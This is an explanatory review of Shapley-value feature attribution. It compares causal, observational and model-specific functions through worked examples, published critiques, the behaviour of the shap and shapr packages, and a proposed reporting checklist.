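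When r evaluations are too many, the analyst can set a lower limit. The algorithm then moves from known groups to neighbouring ones, so that no evaluation repeats a known value, and passes the results to a standard Shapley estimator. In the experiments, the error fell by several orders of magnitude as the limit approached r, and at r only rounding error remained. Standard estimators still had errors with twice as many evaluations.

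These errors are purely computational. The true causal graphs of the data sets are unknown, so Witter and colleagues learned a causal model from each data set and treated its exact scores as the truth. Computing the scores exactly does not test whether the learned model is correct.

### What a wrong arrow does to the scores

The earlier example of weight and blood pressure shows that causal scores can depend heavily on one arrow in the causal graph. For the same patient and data, the formulas in the supplement by Heskes and colleagues give the following scores.

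| Assumed structure | Weight | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight affects blood pressure | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Blood pressure affects weight | 1.36 | 3.84 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| Each affects the other | 2.36 | 2.84 |

Weight ranks first only if it affects blood pressure and blood pressure does not affect it. Reversing that arrow more than halves weight's score. Replacing the arrow with a hidden cause lowers the score by one point, which is half the product of the arrow's strength (0.5), the model's coefficient for blood pressure (0.2) and the patient's excess weight (20). A mistake about a weak arrow therefore changes the scores only slightly here, unlike in the XOR example, where restricting the order of features changed them abruptly. But the error grows with the patient's distance from the mean, so it is largest for unusual patients, whose predictions may most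 need explaining.

Learning the graph from data does not always determine the direction of every link. Witter and colleagues used GRaSP, which searches for a graph that balances fit and simplicity. GRaSP leaves some links without a direction because the data fit both directions equally well. The team then chose a direction for these links with a greedy procedure. In the table, such a choice would change which feature ranks first. The algorithm in *cc-Shapley* can recover directions, but only by assuming that the noise is not normally distributed.

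Witter and colleagues leave the question of how a wrong graph affects their scores to future work. In the meantime, an analyst can compute the scores under every plausible graph and report the range. In this example, the range for weight is 1.36 to 3.

### The model's output and the real outcome

Witter and colleagues treat "do-Shapley" and "causal Shapley" as two names for the same thing, but the two kinds of score require different knowledge. To explain f(X), analysts need to know only how the features affect each other, because they can use the model to compute how the output responds. Hidden causes shared by a feature and Y matter a great deal when explaining Y, but not when explaining f(X).

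The formulas of Jung and colleagues show that the two coincide if no hidden cause links a feature to Y, Y affects none of the features, and the model's output equals the average outcome for every combination of feature values, f(x) = E[Y ∣ x]. Then E[f(X) ∣ do(X_S = x_S)] equals E[Y ∣ do(X_S = x_S)] for every coalition, so the scores are the same. The features may still share hidden causes with each other, as long as the effects remain identifiable. High accuracy on test data does not guarantee that f(x) = E[Y ∣ x] for every combination, because interventions can produce inputs that the test data never contain.

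Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather. Suppose a model predicts monthly drownings from ice cream sales alone. Its average prediction is 2, and it predicts 5 for a month with high sales. Sales are the only feature, so their causal score is 3. This is correct for the model's output, because changing the sales figure would change the prediction. But selling less ice cream would not prevent drownings, so the do-Shapley value of sales for drownings is zero. If the model also included temperature and predicted drownings correctly, it would not use sales. Sales do not affect temperature, so their causal score would then be zero too.

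In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) switch a single feature from 0 to 1 inside the model, leave all other inputs unchanged, and average the change in the prediction over the data. They prove that this average is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. The proof assumes that the data include all relevant variables, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly, and every independence in the data follows from the causal graph. The analyst does not need to know which features cause which others.

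The claim is slightly too strong, because a direct cause can have an average effect of zero even if the data meet all these conditions. This happens, for example, when the cause raises the probability of the outcome in half of the cases and lowers it equally in the other half.

The link to real causes weakens further when a direct cause is missing from the data. In Basu's example, if cancer isn't recorded, a model that predicts shortness of breath from smoking and the X-ray will use both, although neither is a direct cause. Cheng and colleagues accept such features as substitutes for the missing cause. That is reasonable for judging whether the model has learned the right mechanism, but not for choosing a treatment, because changing the X-ray would not help the patient breathe.

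## Choosing a function for a given question

The three characteristic functions measure different things, so the right choice depends on the question. Chen and colleagues proposed using the model-specific function when someone wants to know how a particular model behaves, because the scores should then be "true to the model". If the model is only a means of learning about the world, the scores should be "true to the data", and they recommended the observational function. Their paper includes an experiment for each case.

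### Loan applicants set to the average

The loan experiment used data from LendingClub, a site where people lend money to each other. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether an applicant would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features once by model-specific score and once by observational score. For each ranking, they replaced the values of up to ten top-ranked features with their averages, one after another, and recorded how the predicted log odds of default changed. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default, and a logistic regression is linear on this scale. They considered an explanation better if its ranking made the log odds fall faster.

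Using the model-specific ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. The drop varied widely because it was small for applicants whose values were already close to the average.

This result follows from arithmetic. In a linear model, setting a feature to its mean lowers the output by exactly the feature's model-specific score. If the features with the largest positive scores are set to their means first, no other ranking can lower the log odds more at any step, so the observational function could not have done better. Chen and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. The experiment does show that the two rankings differ a great deal on real data.

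The test also doesn't represent changes an applicant could make. The data include age, which an applicant can't change to the average. Paying off a debt may reduce an applicant's savings, but the experiment leaves every other entry unchanged. How the predicted risk would respond to a real change is a causal question, and the experiment did not include the causal function.

### Forty genes among a thousand

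For the other half of the rule, Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of their activity plus random noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and explained its predictions for many samples. They then ranked the genes by the average size of their scores and counted how many of the 40 appeared near the top.

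The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the model-specific one. Both did better than a random order, which would find about four in every hundred genes.

For example, suppose gene A affects the response and gene B does not, but their activity levels have a correlation of 0.9. Lasso tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group, and it may keep B. Suppose the model is f = x_B, both levels are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and both equal 1 in the case to explain. The model-specific function gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0. The observational function gives B 0.55 and A 0.45, so A at least appears in the ranking.

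That helps a biologist who wants a shortlist of genes to test in the laboratory. But B still ranks above A, even though changing B would not affect the response. A method scores better in the experiment if it spreads credit over correlated genes. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of altering any of them, and the simulation provides no correct answer for that effect because it doesn't specify how the genes affect each other.

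Chen and colleagues also kept the model-specific function but replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. This combination recovered more of the 40 genes than the model-specific function did with Lasso, and was about as effective as the observational function with Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. The benefit therefore came from spreading credit across correlated features, which an analyst can do by changing the model instead of the characteristic function.

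The two experiments illustrate the rule more than they test it. The rule is also ambiguous, because "the data" can mean associations between variables or the effects of changing them. Chen and colleagues describe the gene example as a search for an underlying causal relationship, but the observational function measures only association. They see more promise in rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, which would remove the need to choose between functions.

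### The objection that neither function works

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between the observational and model-specific functions a catch-22. The model-specific function runs the model on unrealistic inputs, while observational scores depend on which features the analyst includes.

To show how an extra feature changes the observational scores, they add a feature C that always equals another feature, B. The effect is easy to see in the earlier model that outputs 1 if two independent conditions, here A and B, both hold. Each condition holds half the time, and each scores 3/8 for a case that meets both. If C joins as a third feature, the observational scores are

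- A: 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/12
- B and C: 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 each.

A's score rises, and B and C together get less than B had alone, even though the predictions are the same. If B is a protected attribute and C a harmless-looking copy of it, two fairness audits of the same model would give B scores of 3/8 and 1/6. An analyst who knows that B causes C can avoid this by using only orderings that place causes before their effects, but Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

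In reply, Chen and colleagues argued that having two functions is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in the right context. This resolves the catch-22 but not Kumar and colleagues' other objections, which apply even when all the functions agree.

Suppose a model outputs the product of three independent features, each with a mean of zero. If their values are 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1. Every coalition except the full one has a value of zero, so each feature scores 1/3 regardless of its size. Yet adding 1 to the smallest feature would raise the output to 11, while adding 1 to the largest would raise it only to 1.1. Kumar and colleagues call such scores uninformative, which is true for small changes. But the features do matter equally in the sense that setting any one of them to its mean would reduce the output to zero.

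Another example has a single feature with a standard normal distribution and the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and therefore a score of 2. This output is the model's maximum, so increasing x would lower it, though the person might conclude from the score that a higher x would improve the result. The score compares the person's output with the average and does not show how changing x would affect the output.

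Three later papers use a stricter standard, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any value would lose that guarantee. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

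An invented example with numerical outputs shows how this can happen. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 4 if x₂ = 1 and 0 if x₂ = 0. For the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₁ alone guarantees the output. But x₁ lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1 if it joins first and raises it from 0.5 to 1 if it joins second. These changes average to zero, so x₁ scores zero, while x₂, which is irrelevant in this case, scores −0.5.

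*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes too far in concluding that Shapley explanations are fundamentally flawed, a conclusion based partly on the claim that they include coalitions that should be excluded. The score of x₂ correctly reflects that x₂ = 0 rules out an output of 4. But someone who wants to know what guaranteed a decision needs a rule, which none of the three characteristic functions provides.

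The online review *Shapley Explanations* fills the gap in Chen and colleagues' rule for choosing a function by distinguishing three kinds of question. The model-specific function answers questions about the model, the observational function answers questions about associations in the world, and the causal function answers questions about effects in the world. The review argues that the dispute over unused features arose because many authors assumed one kind of question and overlooked the others. This is a better guide than a general preference for one function, although it doesn't help with questions that no Shapley score can answer.

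### Debugging a model

An engineer looking for a fault wants to know how the program responds to its inputs, so the model-specific function is appropriate. Explaining the prediction error instead of the output can also help, as in Basu's example. The main assumption is that the background rows represent the comparison the engineer wants to make.

As described earlier, a feature that the model uses can score zero when its effects cancel out, and a large score can come from unrealistic inputs. Either result can mislead the engineer, but comparisons with single background rows can reveal both problems.

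Kumar and colleagues list what data scientists may want to know: whether data processing introduced an error, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, whether it has an inappropriate bias, and whether adding or removing a feature would improve its accuracy. They doubt that data scientists can answer any of these questions directly from Shapley scores. For instance, an engineer who sees a large score for the type of scanner that took an X-ray knows to investigate that feature, but retraining the model without it is a better test of whether the model's accuracy depends on it.

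Users may also trust the scores too much. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP package but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In another study, managers at a company judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. An experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

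### Auditing for proxies

An auditor may ask whether a model uses a protected attribute or whether its output depends on that attribute through proxies. The model-specific function suits the first question. *Shapley Explanations* cites an argument by Merrick and Taly about a moving company whose model considers only sex. Suppose the model recommends every man among the ten past applicants described earlier. Its average output over the ten is 0.9, and its output for a man who lifts well is 1. The model-specific function attributes the whole 0.1 difference to being male. The observational function attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, because all the good lifters are men, and so makes the model look less biased than it is.

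The auditor needs the observational function to find proxies. A model for home loans might omit race but use postcodes closely associated with it. The calculation requires data on race and enough cases to estimate the association, as in the health-survey experiment with body mass index. The value of v for the coalition containing only the protected attribute is a better measure than the attribute's score. In the example with the duplicated feature, learning B alone raises the expected output by 1/4 in both audits, while B's score changes from 3/8 to 1/6.

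Deliberate manipulation can defeat a model-specific audit. Slack and colleagues (cited by Kumar and colleagues) built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the altered rows that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look fair. The observational function doesn't rely on the model's output at such inputs, but it can show only that outputs differ with a protected attribute, not that the attribute had an effect. An audit that has to separate fair routes of influence from unfair ones also needs a causal graph.

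### Advising a person

*Shapley Explanations* contrasts two questions from a loan applicant. "What if I resubmit my application and say that my income is X?" is about the model, and one can answer it by changing the income entry. "What if I increase my income to X?" is about the world, because someone who earns more may also save more, and the model may use savings too. Advice is usually about the world, so it needs the causal function and its assumptions about hidden causes and the arrows in the causal graph.

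But even a correct causal score does not measure how much a person would benefit from changing a feature. If the patient in the earlier example lost the 20 excess kilograms and responded like the average person, the predicted risk would fall by 4 points. Weight's causal score is only 3, because blood pressure is fixed before weight is in half of the orders.

An adviser should therefore calculate the effect of each realistic change directly and use the scores only to decide which changes to examine. *Shapley Explanations* notes that predicting the result for a particular person requires equations for how each feature arises from its causes, not just a graph. Kumar and colleagues point to methods that consider only features people can change and search for changes that would reverse a decision. These methods avoid recommending a different age, and they can also handle a model like 2 − (x −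 1)², where moving further from the average makes the result worse.

An adviser who wants to improve the person's health, and not just the prediction, must also estimate effects on the real outcome.

### Studying a natural process

The right function for a researcher depends on what they plan to do next. The observational function is suitable for finding informative measurements, such as a shortlist of genes for further testing. This use requires a model that predicts well and enough data to estimate the dependence between features. The ranking can still include genes that have no effect, and a common effect can reverse the sign of an association, as in the breakfast and diabetes example.

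A researcher who wants to know what would happen if a gene were switched off needs either do-Shapley values, which concern the real outcome, or a direct estimate of that effect. Both require a causal graph and identifiable effects. A ranking of features can't replace this causal knowledge, but an experiment that alters the gene can supply it where it is missing.

Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have used attribution scores to make three unsupported claims: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that the feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon. The second claim is wrong even in the simplest case. In the earlier salary model, age scored 6 for a person of 55, but one more year of age would raise the predicted salary by only 0.4.

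### What current software computes

Many analysts use whichever function their software provides. The Python package *shap* usually provides the model-specific function, while the R package *shapr* provides the observational one.

According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer, which explains tree models, has used an "auto" setting by default since version 0.47. With this setting, the software computes the model-specific function if the user supplies background data, for which the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 rows. Otherwise, it uses a "path-dependent" method. At each split on a known feature, this method follows the branch that matches the case. At a split on a dropped feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that took each one.

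The path-dependent method resembles the observational function but cannot replace it in a search for proxies. Kumar and colleagues note that it does not credit unused features, because the trees contain no information about how those features are distributed. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, where two features are always equal, the method would give x₂ a score of zero if the tree split only on x₁, compared with 0.25 under the observational function.

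For other models, KernelExplainer replaces missing features with values from the background data, so it computes the model-specific function. By default, its regression selects only ten features, so in a model with more than ten, a score of zero can result from this setting. LinearExplainer lets the user choose between what the SHAP documentation calls "true to the model" and "true to the data" by selecting a masker, the component that fills in missing features. The Impute masker fills them in from correlations with the observed features.

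*Package 'shapr'* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, May 2026), the manual for version 1.0.8, lists the arguments that select the function in R. The user must choose an estimation method through `approach`. Olsen describes the other settings in the table.

| Package and setting | Function |
|---|---|
| shap: TreeExplainer with background data | Model-specific |
| shap: TreeExplainer without background data | Path-dependent approximation |
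| shap: KernelExplainer | Model-specific |
| shap: LinearExplainer, Independent or Partition masker | Model-specific |
| shap: LinearExplainer, Impute masker | Observational |
| shapr: default causal settings, any `approach` except "independence" | Observational |
| shapr: `approach = "independence"`, default causal settings | Model-specific |
| shapr: `confounding = TRUE`, no causal ordering | Model-specific |
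| shapr: `causal_ordering` and `confounding` for each group | Causal |
| shapr: `asymmetric = TRUE` and `causal_ordering`, no `confounding` | Observational, causes first |

None of the three shap explainers takes a causal graph as input. Their documentation calls the model-specific function "interventional" and says that it handles dependence according to the rules of causal inference, citing Janzing and colleagues. A user could easily take this to mean that the scores include effects between real features. The *shapr* documentation warns that KernelSHAP may be completely wrong when features are highly dependent. This is true only if the user wants to estimate the observational function, which Jullum and colleagues take as the definition of a SHAP value.

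Sarpong and Commey recommend the model-specific version of TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data. They suggest discussing the observational version as well when features are structurally correlated, for example when one column is calculated from another. This default suits debugging, but an analyst who wants to find proxies or advise a patient should think further before accepting it.

### What a report should state

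Because the function changes the scores, Sarpong and Commey call the Shapley value of a feature an "underdetermined quantity" unless the report also names the function. They propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution scores:

1. the model, its training data and the exact output that the scores explain, such as a probability or log odds;
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling before display;
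3. the baseline or reference distribution, with the number of samples;
4. the characteristic function;
5. how the software chose coalitions;
6. which axioms the method satisfies;
7. the approximation error, random seeds and number of samples;
8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when someone randomises the model's weights;
9. at least one measure of how well the scores reflect the model and one of how stable they are;
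10. known problems that may affect this case.

Their example of a short report is for a credit risk model with 14 features. The scores are model-specific, come from TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows, and explain the probability of default. They warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. They add that the function gives too little credit to the joint effect of these two features, but this does not follow from the correlation. In a linear model, for instance, the two scores add up to exactly the change in output from setting both inputs to their averages.

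When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their characteristic functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation errors. An analyst should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. By this standard, different scores from the default settings of shap and shapr do not contradict each other, because the packages compute different quantities.

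The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers most of what a reader needs to reproduce the scores, but it has no separate item for the question the scores are used to answer. It also doesn't require a causal graph, although causal scores mean little without one. A report on causal scores should therefore also state the assumed arrows and hidden common causes, and the reasons for assuming them.
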